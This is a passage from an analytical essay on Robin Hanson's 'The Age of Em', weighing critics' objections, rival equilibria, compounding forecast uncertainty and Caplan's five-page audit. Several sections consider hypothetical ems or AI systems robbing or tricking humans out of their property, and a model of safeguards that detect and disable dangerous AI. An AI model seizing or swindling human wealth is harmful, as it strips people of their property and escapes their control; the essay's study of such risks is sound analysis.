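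Farrell also mentioned the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's model of a jungle, which illustrates his point more sharply than the novels do. In the model, the strong take what they like from the weak. Suppose three ems want three computers of different speeds. The strongest em takes the fastest computer, the next takes the second fastest, and the weakest gets the slowest. Nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, which is what economists usually mean by efficient. So an efficient outcome can come from force as well as from trade. But the example assumes the computers already exist. If ems expected robbery, they would build fewer computers, which is some reason to protect property in a growing economy.

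In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Farrell was confusing weather with climate. Forecasters can't predict the weather in a particular place months ahead, but they can predict how a lasting change such as carbon emissions will shift the distribution of weather. Hanson was trying to do the same for society. He asked what anyone could gain from looking at samples of possible futures without learning something about the distribution. He also pointed out that Farrell's preference for a future of hierarchies was a claim about the overall outcome, which was the kind of thing Farrell said we couldn't know.

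Hanson then asked whether Farrell really believed that moves away from efficient practices were as likely as moves toward them. He guessed that Farrell didn't, and thought Farrell had mistaken a single point with wide uncertainty around it for a confident prediction.

Hanson is right that a tendency is enough to make a forecast better than a guess, and Farrell's wording allows for one. But a tendency toward efficiency doesn't settle the game above, where clans can haggle for a very long time because each is acting in its own interest. The comparison with climate has the same problem. In simple physical models, the Earth has two stable climates under today's sunlight, the current one and a frozen one in which ice reflects most of the light back into space. The planet's history determines which one it is in. Climate scientists can also check their models against long records, whereas nobody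 has observed an em society.

Farrell's argument is weaker on the alternative, because he shows that a world of exploited gogols is imaginable but not that it would last. A neighbouring society that treated its ems well might outproduce it, depending on how well ems work under coercion. His objection gives forecasters good reason to look for rivals to Hanson's scenario, but they then need to examine whether each rival would last.

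### The institutions Hanson favours

Hanson already recommends the book's prediction markets and combinatorial auctions to humans. Baum got the impression that Hanson had built his hopes for a better world into his vision of ems. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander called the book partly a manifesto, a chance for Hanson to explain his favourite schemes to people who came for science fiction.

Combinatorial auctions help buyers who want several things together. Suppose a clan would pay $10 for two neighbouring racks of hardware but only $2 for either one alone. If a city sells the racks separately, the clan may pay $6 for the first and then be outbid for the second. In a combinatorial auction, it can bid $10 for the pair, and the city accepts the set of compatible bids with the highest total. Hanson suggests cities could use such auctions in place of zoning. He also suggests decision markets, which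 are prediction markets in which traders bet on what would happen if a city or firm chose a particular policy.

Hanson defended both schemes in *Baum on Age of Em* as examples of progress in social technology. A reader asked why ems would adopt them when they "haven't caught on at all in the present". Another reader mentioned easier divorce, which spread widely in about fifty years. That is a fair example of such progress, but it is weak evidence about auctions.

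Hanson's later writing suggests a better answer. In a passage that a commenter quotes on Overcoming Bias, he argues that selection between cultures has become very weak. He says that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite culture, and that because of wealth and peace, "cultures hardly ever die anymore". If he is right, an institution's failure to spread today is poor evidence that it would fail in a harsher world.

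But the same argument limits what Hanson can predict about ems, because selection needs a variety of practices as well as the threat of failure. A firm can set up a prediction market on its own. Thousands of firms can try it, and those that make better decisions can grow and copy their teams. An auction for a city's space requires the whole city to take part, and Hanson expects most ems to live in a handful of cities, or perhaps just one. If there are three cities, the winner may owe its success to an early start or cheap power rather than to its auction, and if there is only one, there is no competition between cities to select anything.

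The forecast is therefore more plausible for prediction markets inside firms than for auctions across cities. Even inside firms, the rule implies only that ems will use whatever works best, which might be something nobody has invented yet. To check whether the forecaster's own tastes influenced the forecast, one could give the rule and the premises to economists who have never promoted either scheme and see whether they arrive at the same institutions.

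### Whether governments could limit copying

Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could restrict copying, and he briefly discusses such laws among the variations on his main scenario. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, gives a more general account of when such a restriction could hold. Assadi is concerned with futures in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks it did with the rise of agriculture. In principle, a world government or strong coordination among many states could prevent this. So could a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a slow-growing society survive beside a fast-growing one.

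A worldwide limit on copying could be an equilibrium. If every country enforces the limit and punishes violators, no country gains by breaking it alone. Whether the limit would last depends on how quickly other countries notice a violation. Suppose a country with 1 percent of world output secretly starts copying workers, and its economy doubles every year while the rest of the world barely grows. It overtakes all the others combined in just under seven years. If its economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects, it does so in about seven months. The limit would therefore be much easier to defend if the em economy grew more slowly.

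Hanson's doubts about the necessary surveillance are hard to reconcile with his own forecast, which includes police spurs that could search private records and report only the crimes they find. A government that licensed a few ems to inspect everyone else's computers might be able to enforce a ban on all other copying. It would have to act early, because once ems do most of the work, they and their owners will have a lot to lose from a ban. The same technology could therefore support either outcome, and which one occurs may depend on the order of events.

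### Whether humans keep their property

Hanson bases his hope that ems will leave humans their property on an analogy with retirees. He argues that we don't rob retirees partly because we have social ties to them, and partly because robbing them would threaten laws and markets we all rely on. He admits that workers today expect to retire, whereas ems don't expect to become human. But old ems will also retire and will be vulnerable in similar ways.

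Assadi makes a related argument about AI systems in *The case for AI property rights*. If a coalition of them seized human property, each member would have to worry that it was next. Even a member whose property was safe would find little to buy, because others would stop working and investing. Among ems, the old would have the most reason to worry. Hanson expects ems to fall behind younger rivals within a few subjective centuries and then retire, often at slow speeds. A fast em might see slow retired ems and humans as similar targets.

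This protection depends on ems believing that the robbery would spread. AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview about the argument, discusses the British settlers in Tasmania, who took the island from its Aboriginal people and still respected property among themselves. Robbers can feel safe if a clear line separates them from their victims, and the line between ems and biological humans is very clear.

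Trickery is a different danger because it could take humans' wealth while leaving the property system intact. Baum expected ems to "trick, threaten, or otherwise entice" humans into giving up their wealth, so that humans would die out or scrape by. Hanson replied that some people have always been much smarter than others, yet the less smart have usually kept their wealth. Intelligence and wealth correlate only weakly today, and retirees control great wealth although they tend to be weaker physically, mentally and socially.

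Those examples show that owners don't need to be the cleverest people. But the differences in ability in those examples were all within the ordinary human range. A kilo-em could spend almost three subjective years preparing an offer that a human considers for one day. Humans would need em advisers to keep up, and in a world with few clans, an adviser and the em trying to swindle its client might be copies of the same person.

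Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, works out when a stronger party would choose not to rob a weaker one. In his basic model, an AI that wants human-owned zinc does best by stealing it unpunished, next best by buying it, and worst by stealing it and being caught. The humans are safe if their threat of punishment is credible. Thompson then removes that threat and finds other protections. Humans might flee to a rival AI, and that risk discourages any one AI from taking too much. A patient AI with no rivals might leave humans enough to stay productive. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity might pay in advance for goods that humans would otherwise refuse to make.

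All three protections depend on humans producing something worth having. In Hanson's forecast, few humans can earn a wage, so the remaining protection is punishment, which other ems would have to carry out.

Caplan's estimate of the yearly risk, in his review on Bet On It, doesn't depend on how ems might take the property. With a 0.5 percent risk in each of a hundred em generations, it works out as

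1 − 0.995^100 = 0.39, or 39 percent.

Caplan never said how many generations he had in mind, and the risk depends on that number. If a generation lasts 25 years, there are 40 generations in a kilo-em's thousand years and the risk is 18 percent. If it lasts 200 years, closer to the length of an em's working life, there are five generations and the risk is 2.5 percent.

The formula also assumes that each generation faces the same risk, regardless of what earlier generations did. Em generations would overlap and share clans, laws and courts, so their risks would probably be correlated. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that em law gives humans no real protection, in which case each generation has a 10 percent chance of taking everything. Otherwise, the protection never fails. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 percent, but the risk over a hundred generations is only about 5 percent.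 If each generation, considered separately, has a 0.5 percent chance of being willing to take everything, the total risk can be anywhere from 0.5 to 50 percent, depending on how the generations' risks are correlated. Caplan's figure is near the top of that range.

The risk could also rise as the ems who remember humans retire. If the risk per generation climbed steadily from 0.5 to 2 percent over the hundred generations, the cumulative risk would be about 72 percent. But Hanson expects the human share of wealth to shrink, which would leave less to gain from taking it.

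Hanson did not dispute the calculation when he answered on Overcoming Bias. In his reply to Hanson, Caplan said the argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within a year, and asked what was wrong with it. Caplan's own figure of 39 percent doesn't quite imply that, since it is less than an even chance and refers to losing property rather than dying. Over two years, though, the same assumptions give 63 percent.

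The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, so the calculation is most useful for working backward from an acceptable total risk. To keep the total below 5 percent over a hundred independent generations, the risk in each must stay below about one in 2,000. The retiree analogy can't justify an estimate that low. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) is more open about a similar danger. It grants that a sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights and take all physical capital, and states that its analysis assumes this won't happen. Hanson's prediction of a wealthy human retirement should likewise be presented as assuming that emulations won't take human property.

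### How to list the rivals

A forecaster can look for rival equilibria in five steps:

1. Describe the predicted outcome as a pattern of behaviour, and check that nobody would gain by leaving it alone.
2. Look for other patterns in history, in critics' objections and in novels, and put each through the same check.
3. Work out who would have to move together to get from one pattern to another, and how many of them.
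4. Identify what would select each pattern. Competition can do it if many groups try different practices, keep the gains and can fail. Otherwise the outcome may depend on the starting point, an agreement or force.
5. If nothing clearly selects one pattern, keep the rivals in the forecast and mark every later prediction that depends on the choice.

Nepotism makes a good exercise because both suppressing it and practising it pass the first check. Hanson thinks favouritism within clans would be a worse problem than favouritism within families is today, and that ems would need strong policies to suppress it. If everyone hires on merit and punishes favouritism, a manager who favours copies of herself loses her job. But if every clan favours its own members, a clan that hires on merit gives jobs to other clans and gets none in return.

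Competition among many firms should favour merit, because each firm keeps the profit from better hiring and its owner can order every manager to change at once. Courts face weaker pressure to change. Everyone in a city benefits from impartial judges, but if one clan's judges stop favouring it, only that clan loses, and there are few other cities to learn from. Hanson also expects nepotism to make professional experts less reliable. A forecaster could therefore predict merit in firms with some confidence, but treat both merit and nepotism as possible among judges and experts. The forecaster would then mark as uncertain any prediction that depends on honest em judges and advisers, such as the safety of human property.

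## Combining uncertain claims and stating confidence

A forecaster who has judged each prediction separately still has to say how much to trust them together. A scenario made of hundreds of fairly likely claims can be almost certain to contain an error. Readers also need to know whether the errors are likely to be scattered or to make whole chapters wrong.

### Hanson's three probabilities

Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* quotes the three figures Hanson gives for his book as a whole. Hanson puts the chance that the exact scenario will happen at "much less than one in a thousand". If the key assumptions hold, he expects at least 30 percent of future situations to be "usefully informed" by his analysis. Without assuming them, he expects at least 10 percent.

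The first figure shows very little about the quality of the predictions. If 66 independent claims are each 90 percent likely, the chance that all are right is below one in a thousand, and the book makes hundreds of claims.

The other two figures suggest how likely Hanson thought his premises were. If his analysis were useful only when the premises held, then

P(useful) = P(premises hold) × P(useful if they hold).

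Putting in 0.10 and 0.30 gives the premises a chance of one in three.

One in three is only a rough reading of Hanson's figures. Both are minimums, and if he really expected to inform 60 percent of situations given his premises, the same 10 percent would imply a one-in-six chance that the premises hold. The analysis might also be useful if they fail. Sandberg thinks the argument for very fast growth works for any copyable software worker, whether or not it began as a human brain. If the book informed 5 percent of situations in worlds without ems, the chance that the premises hold would be (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.30 − 0.05), or 20 percent. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he claims expertise on what would follow from cheap ems, but less on how likely they are to be the next huge change. One in three is therefore a guess at what he believed in 2016, and later events give reasons to revise it.

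### Chains and stars

A common objection to detailed forecasts is that uncertainty compounds. How badly it does so depends on how the claims are connected.

In a chain of claims, each claim depends on the one before it. If each of ten claims has a 90 percent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the tenth has a 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, chance of being right. At 80 percent per claim, that chance is about 11 percent.

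In a star, many claims depend on one premise but not on each other. The table compares a star with a chain, assuming that the star's premise holds and that a failed step in the chain makes every later claim wrong.

| Number of claims | Chance for each | Chance that all are right | Average number right in a chain | Average number right in a star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 5.9 | 9 |
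| 10 | 80% | 11% | 3.6 | 8 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.003% | 9.0 | 90 |
| 100 | 80% | one in five billion | 4.0 | 80 |

Multiplying the claims' probabilities gives the same chance that every claim is right for a chain and a star, but the two differ in how many claims are right on average. At 90 percent per claim, going from 10 claims to 100 adds an average of about three correct claims to a chain and 81 to a star. In a star, the expected share of correct claims stays the same as the forecaster adds more, but it does depend on the premise. If the premise has only a one-in-three chance of being true, and every claim is wrong without it, an expected share of 80 percent falls to 27 percent.

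People often get the wrong answer when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the stages leading to it. *Multiple stage fallacy*, which presents an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses an example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent. Passing the first four stages was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so the probabilities for the later stages should have been higher.

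Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, so they can make almost anything look impossible by splitting it into enough stages. His advice never to reason this way goes too far, because the multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, and writing out the stages helps to find the weakest one. But his warning applies to ems, because if wages did fall as Hanson predicts, that would be evidence that clans compete, which would make Hanson's other predictions that rely on competition more likely.

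Connections between stages can also have the opposite effect. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model in which four safeguards against an AI catastrophe each have a 50 percent chance of failing, so the chance that all four fail is 6.25 percent. One safeguard is that AI systems have safe goals, and a second is that people can detect and disable dangerous systems. Grossi supposes that half the methods for detecting and disabling them rely on AI that already has safe goals. If nobody has built such AI, those methods are unavailable, so the chance that the second safeguard fails rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 9.4 percent.

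Grossi also considers safeguards that nobody has thought of. Adding one with an even chance of failing halves the original 6.25 percent chance, and adding four cuts it to 0.39 percent. Since nobody knows how many there are, he sees no sensible basis for any particular figure. Hanson's forecast has a similar problem. Critics found several unstated premises, and each additional one would lower the chance that the forecast applies, but nobody can count those not yet found.

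A claim can be right even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose each claim in a ten-link chain has a 90 percent chance of being right if the previous claim is right and a 30 percent chance if it is wrong. The tenth claim then has about a 75 percent chance of being right, even though the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent. For example, Hanson bases his prediction of cooling pipes on huge, dense cities, but ems in many smaller cities might need similar pipes if they packed their hardware as tightly.

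### Errors with a common cause

Claims that don't depend on each other can still fail together if they share a hidden assumption. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan checks five random pages and rejects predictions on quite different subjects for the same reason, that he expects ems to be docile.

If a forecaster makes a hundred claims about em society, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, about 80 will be right, and almost certainly between 70 and 90. But the errors might all depend on whether ems are docile. To use invented numbers, there might be a 20 percent chance that ems are docile, with 40 claims right if they are and 90 if they aren't. The average is still 80 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40), but the forecaster now has a one in five chance of being wrong about most of the claims, which would almost never happen with independent errors.

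Claims that share an assumption can be wrong together, and adding more of them doesn't reduce this risk. A forecaster can show the risk by naming the assumption and giving one probability for the claims if it holds and another if it fails. Hanson's list of em traits would benefit from this because he derives every trait from what makes people productive today, so most of them could be wrong at once.

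### Sorting claims from the book

*The Age of Em* links its claims in chains, in stars and through common causes. The table sorts some of the main ones by what they depend on and what depends on them.

| Claim | What it needs | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The economy doubles about every month | Very fast factories, or a repeat of past jumps in growth | Short-lived capital, an era of a year or two, the typical em speed |
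| The typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human | The doubling time | Strong clustering in cities |
| Kilo-ems must be within 15 kilometres to meet without a lag | The speed of light and human reaction time | Where kilo-ems can work together |
| Wages fall close to running costs | Cheap copying and competing clans | Long working hours, values like those of farmers, leaner software |
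| Work teams under strain swear | Ems who react to stress as people do | Almost nothing |

The doubling time deserves the most attention because much depends on it and the evidence for it is rough. Hanson's era of a year or two would contain 12 to 24 monthly doublings. The evidence better supports a doubling time of one year. If the era still ended after the same number of doublings, it would then last 12 to 24 years.

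In the book's chapter summaries, Hanson also predicts that fast growth will make capital less durable and one-use products more attractive. Fast growth leads investors to discount future income more heavily. If they can double their money every month elsewhere, $100 that arrives in six months is worth only $1.56 today. A machine that earns $100 a month is then worth $87.50 if it lasts three months and almost exactly $100 if it lasts a year, so nobody would pay much extra for durability. If money doubles only once a year, the same machines are worth about $268 and $841. Durability is then worth paying for, and the prediction of throwaway equipment becomes much weaker.

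A slower economy would also affect cities. A kilo-em experiences about 83 years during one monthly doubling, and Hanson expects ems who run slower than this to see their jobs change before their careers end. If the economy took a year to double, an em running at only 83 times human speed would also experience 83 years per doubling. It could talk comfortably with others up to 180 kilometres away, so it would have less reason to live in a crowded centre. A kilo-em's limit would still be 15 kilometres, but fewer ems might run that fast.

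Hanson also bases many other predictions on the wage prediction. He expects poorer ems to care more about honour, religion and hierarchy, as he thinks farmers did, and to show off less than we do. Programmers now often accept slower programs to save their own time, but he expects em programmers to work harder to make programs fast, because their labour would be cheaper compared with hardware.

A claim that depends on another may hold even if only a weaker version of the other is true. For example, programmers would write leaner software if their labour became much cheaper, even if wages stayed more than four times as high as running costs. So a forecaster should record how wrong each claim could be before the claims that depend on it fail.

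### Why detail makes a scenario convincing

Readers do not naturally treat extra detail as a reason for doubt. In a classic 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known example, Linda is single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. People tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

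*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated the experiment. Some participants rated the chance that Linda was a bank teller and others the chance that she was a feminist bank teller, on a scale from 1 (extremely improbable) to 6 (extremely probable). The average ratings were 2.43 for the bank teller and 3.38 for the feminist bank teller. A second wave gave nearly the same result.

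Professional forecasters can also mistakenly judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Adding a possible cause more than tripled the average estimate, even though the first group's question covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion.

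Hanson's forecast contains many causal chains of this kind. For example, ems meet in virtual reality, which reduces congestion, so cities grow and need enormous cooling pipes. Each added step makes the forecast more coherent but less likely to be true as a whole. Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* applies the same warning to futurists, whose detailed histories of the future can sound more plausible with each added detail.

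In his review, Sandberg discusses the criticism that scenario planning encourages the conjunction fallacy. Planners answer that readers should judge each scenario together with the others in its set, because the details are meant to draw them into a range of possibilities, not to convince them that one story is true. Hanson can't fully use this answer, since he develops only one scenario at length. He calls it the centre of a cluster, but readers have to imagine most of the other scenarios in it themselves. Tversky and Kahneman's view leaves room for his method. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could badly mislead anyone who used them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

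Calling the details plausible instead of probable doesn't seem to help. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people for extreme low and high outcomes for the coronavirus pandemic or the housing market in Britain. People asked for extreme but "plausible" values gave much the same answers as people asked for extreme but "probable" ones. Only people asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme answers. A follow-up analysis showed that participants understood "plausible" and "probable" in similar ways. Hanson often calls his conclusions plausible, and many readers will probably assume he means likely.

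On Slate Star Codex, Alexander noted Hanson's 30 and 10 percent estimates and agreed that Hanson was not explicitly overconfident. But he found it odd that someone with such doubts would spend two pages on the swear words of the far future, and he thought this detail was implicitly overconfident. The Bayesian Investor reviewer also found it odd that democracy gets less than twice as much space as swearing. He was often tempted to call Hanson overconfident, but thought Hanson was clearly better than most writers at admitting uncertainty, and expected that many more caveats would have been annoying to read.

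Hanson replied to Farrell that he had put wide uncertainty around a single point. This also answers the charge of overconfidence, because a precise figure is compatible with wide uncertainty. An engineer designing a bridge may assume a load of 412 tonnes, because the calculation needs some number, while knowing that the real load could be half or double that. Hanson likewise had to assume a kind of city before he could work out the pipes.

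The defence justifies the method but only partly justifies the book. The engineer would state the range beside the number, whereas Hanson's three probabilities cover everything from light signals to romance, so they don't help a reader decide how much more to trust the wage prediction than the one about swearing. Alexander's example is less damaging than it looks, because an error about whether ems swear would affect two pages and little else. An error in the single figure for the doubling time could do far more harm.

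### What "usefully informed" could mean

Checking Hanson's 30 percent requires deciding what counts as a situation and what counts as useful. A natural test would compare people who have read the book with people who know only its premises. Both groups would assign probabilities to the same questions about an em world, such as whether most wages are within a factor of four of running costs, and a judge would score their forecasts once the answers were known.

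The Brier score is a common way to do this. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose non-readers say 50 percent and readers say 80 percent. The non-readers score 0.25 either way, while the readers score 0.04 if wages do fall that far and 0.64 if they don't. Over many such questions, the readers do better only if events they call 80 percent likely happen more than 65 percent of the time.

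The scoring also has to include the cases where the book misleads. Readers who chose between 80 and 20 percent by tossing a coin would still beat the non-readers on about half the questions, more than Hanson's 30 percent, but their average score would be worse. A more demanding version of his claim would be that readers do better on average across a list of questions someone else chose in advance.

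The value of a forecast also depends on how much other people have already studied the subject. Hanson has argued that perhaps a hundred times as many people work on the consequences of standard AI as on those of ems, although AI is probably not a hundred times more likely. He adds that early work on a neglected scenario makes the fastest progress, so thinkers should spread their attention across scenarios more evenly than the probabilities alone would suggest.

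Sandberg tested this intuition in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* He assumed that one of several scenarios will happen and that the benefit equals the square root of the effort spent on it beforehand. To his surprise, this favoured a less even split when the probabilities were known. In his model, a scenario that is ten times more likely than another should get a hundred times the effort, so Hanson's hundred-to-one split would be right if AI were ten times more likely than ems. But when the probabilities were pure guesswork, an even split was best. Since people know little about the odds of distant futures and further work on one scenario quickly yields less, Sandberg concluded that Hanson was right and that people should explore as many scenarios as they can. The book may therefore be worth writing even with a 10 percent chance of being useful, though that chance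 is too low to justify relying on it.

### Finding the smallest change that overturns a prediction

Sandberg's review also suggests testing a single scenario, without writing a dozen others, by looking for the smallest change in its assumptions that would radically change the outcome. For example, he asks what it would take to make lives precious, or to make change slow. He recommends first trying plausible changes to the numbers to gauge how robust the scenario is. Replacing a monthly doubling time with a yearly one would be one such change.

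Hanson's question about precious lives can be worked through using spurs, which are copies that an employer ends and replaces with fresh ones. Life has little value in his forecast partly because this practice saves employers money. According to Hanson, spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, though they lose the chance to learn from their work.

Suppose again that an em costs $2 for each hour it experiences. A lasting em that works 12 hours a day and rests for the other 12 costs $48 a day, or $4 per hour of work. Spurs who never rest cost $24 for the same 12 hours of work, so the employer saves $2 an hour by using them. If the lasting em cost three times as much as spurs per hour of work, instead of twice as much, the employer would save $4 an hour.

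If one premise changed slightly, so that employers had to pay $2 to $4 for each new copy, a spur that lasts an hour would no longer save them money. Employers would then use longer spurs, because a $4 fee spread over a 12-hour shift adds only 33 cents an hour. They would give up day-long spurs too only if the fee reached $24 to $48, which is at most what it costs to run a lasting em for one day.

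At that price, employers would do better to keep a worker after its shift, and spurs would no longer do most of the work. An employer could still replace a worker for $48, so lives would not be precious in the way ours are. But most ems would expect to wake up the next day, and far fewer would need to think of their own ending as something other than death.

Most of the economic conclusions would still hold under this change. An hour of work would cost $4 to $6 instead of $2, which is still close to the cost of keeping an em running. Growth would slow only a little if factories remained the main bottleneck, and the limits on signals and body size would not change.

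Technology alone is unlikely to make copying this expensive. Hanson expects that ems can afford a backup every five minutes of experience, and running an em for five minutes costs 17 cents in this example. Starting a new copy may cost more than storing one, but probably not a hundred times more. The fee would have to come from a tax, a licence or a clan that charged for each use of its members. Even a modest tax on copies could therefore remove the spurs while leaving ems cheap, numerous and poorly paid.

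## Auditing the finished forecast

A forecaster can have someone else check a sample of the finished predictions. Hanson and Caplan did this with five random pages of *The Age of Em*. Caplan concluded that the book was about 80 percent wrong, and Hanson calculated 63 percent from the same verdicts.

### Two standards for judging a prediction

Hanson asked critics to grade his predictions mainly on whether they follow from consensus theory, given the premises, rather than on whether the critics personally believe them.

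A reader can answer the first question without believing in ems, because the forecast is conditional. In their classification of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala put Hanson's 1994 claim about mass unemployment in the same conditional category.

A prediction can pass only one of the two tests. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times thought it old-fashioned to predict that male ems would prefer youthful, fertile-looking partners and that female ems would prefer wealth and status. Hanson replied in *Age of Em Criticism* that he had cited research on mate preferences. That is a good answer on the first test, but a reader could accept the research on humans and still doubt that it describes people who choose their own virtual bodies.

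Hanson also wanted critics to give an overall score. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that almost anyone can find some forecasts that look mistaken in a book with hundreds of them, and that readers who hear about a few disagreements can't tell how reliable the critic thinks the rest are. He therefore asked Caplan to rank him on accuracy and number of forecasts in the imagined contest with tenured social scientists.

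Caplan answered on Econlib that Hanson would rank at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for number of forecasts. He thought at least 90 percent of the details would be wrong if employers copied docile people and enslaved them. He wished Hanson had spent far more time defending his foundations against the alternatives, as Hanson did in an earlier paper on futarchy, a form of government guided by prediction markets.

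The accuracy rank mostly answers the second question. If Caplan is right that no standard theory covers which people get emulated, standard theory doesn't contradict Hanson on that point. The rank also implies that a fifth of the professors would be more than 90 percent wrong.

An audit should consider both accuracy and the number of forecasts, because a cautious forecaster can raise accuracy by making fewer forecasts. A professor who makes 20 safe forecasts and gets 18 right is more accurate than one who makes 400 and gets 280 right. The second professor supplies far more correct forecasts, but also 120 wrong ones that readers can't identify.

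### The five-page test

Hanson couldn't see how docility would affect most of the book, so he challenged Caplan on Twitter to check five random pages. Caplan limited the draw to the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, three of the book's six parts. A random number generator gave him pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. He quoted 23 passages from them in *Hanson's Predictions* and commented on each. The table shows how Hanson later sorted the comments.

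| Page | Subject | Passages quoted | Set aside by Hanson | Accepted by Caplan | Rejected by Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | Growth and innovation | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 216 | Cities | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 241 | Mass and niche labour markets | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 304 | Identity | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 336 | Humans in the em era | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 23 | 4 | 7 | 12 |

Caplan wrote "Agree" beside the prediction that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. He called three passages "Very vague, but ok". One of them predicted only that larger cities could allow great increases in social complexity, and another that ems in mass and niche labour markets would live differently from us, "but in different ways". Hanson predicted that large labour markets would tend to have large clans, but Caplan objected that docile ems would belong to their owners' teams and had no reason to form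 clans. In response to a passage about copied teams sharing parks and neighbourhoods, he said he would need "a lot of background information just to know what this means".

Caplan admitted he didn't quite know how to score all this and invited suggestions. He settled on "only 80% wrong", down from his earlier estimate of 90% or more.

Hanson numbered the passages and counted the rejections again on Overcoming Bias. He set aside the one passage Caplan couldn't judge and one where they disagreed about the word "participate". Hanson had written that humans could watch recordings of fast em events but not participate in them, and Caplan answered that chief executives participate in their firms without following every detail. Hanson set aside two more because he thought Caplan had misread them. That left 12 rejections in 19 passages, or 63 percent. Six of the 12 came from the assumption that ems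 are docile, and Hanson said that without it Caplan would score him as only 31 percent wrong.

Hanson is right that Caplan misread one of the two passages. Hanson had written that redistributing money among retired humans would not discourage them from working, and Caplan replied that taxes would discourage ems. It is less clear that Caplan misread the other. Hanson wrote in the book that if most ems lived in a few cities, "nations and cities would merge". Caplan took this to mean that nations would merge with each other, and he thought the em era was too short for that. Hanson says he meant only that people who live in the few biggest cities must also live in the few biggest nations. Caplan's reading is understandable, and an author should not be the one to decide whether it is wrong. Putting both passages back in the count as rejections raises the share only to 67 percent.

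The vague passages make a bigger difference. Caplan never explained his 80 percent. Leaving out the three vague passages and counting as wrong everything else he didn't accept gives 16 of 20, or 80 percent, but he may have reached the figure some other way.

Hanson's 31 percent is too favourable to him because he assumes that Caplan would have accepted all six passages if ems were not docile. Caplan had a second objection to one of them, the prediction that ems, who never fall physically ill, might use temporary mental illness as an excuse instead. This puzzled him because the book elsewhere describes "software rot", the gradual decay of old software. Caplan also accepted one prediction only on the assumption that ems are docile. He called the claim that ems may leave humans their property "basically right" on that condition, and otherwise expected the peace to end within a year or two. Counting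 both passages as rejections gives 8 rejections in 19.

| How to count | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's count | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Restore the two passages Hanson called misread | 14 of 21 | 67% |
| Leave out the three vague passages | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Leave out the vague passages and count all others not accepted | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Treat the six docility objections as acceptances | 6 of 19 | 32% |
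| Do the same, but correct the two verdicts described above | 8 of 19 | 42% |
| Leave out the six passages altogether | 6 of 13 | 46% |

The last row fits Hanson's preferred standard best. If the personality of ems is an unstated premise, a judge testing the reasoning should grant it, and these six objections then don't bear on whether the reasoning is sound. Caplan still rejected nearly half of what remained, and he noted that the reasoning from Hanson's own premises seemed shaky in several places.

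Hanson also had a fair complaint about these rejections. He had asked for a comparison with the academic literature, and he pointed out that he had cited many sources while Caplan had cited none. He thought the two of them would make little further progress until other professional economists joined in.

### What five pages can establish

The sample is small, at 19 passages. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested ways of putting error bars on small sets of right-or-wrong results. They found that the usual textbook formula gave ranges that were too narrow, and they recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval instead. For 12 rejections in 19, the Wilson interval runs from about 41 to 81 percent. Roughly, these are the rejection rates for the three parts of the book that would fit the result if the 19 passages were independent random draws. Both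 men's figures fall within this range, so the test can't settle whether Caplan would reject 63 or 80 percent of the claims.

The passages were not independent, because Caplan drew pages and each page deals with one subject. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in reading tests with several questions about each text. Someone who misunderstands a text may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one text provide less information than ten questions about ten texts. When Miller allowed for this grouping in three tests of language models, the error bars became 1.1 to 3 times as wide.

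A standard formula from survey research, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked on real test results, estimates the loss. Grouping multiplies the variance of the result by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

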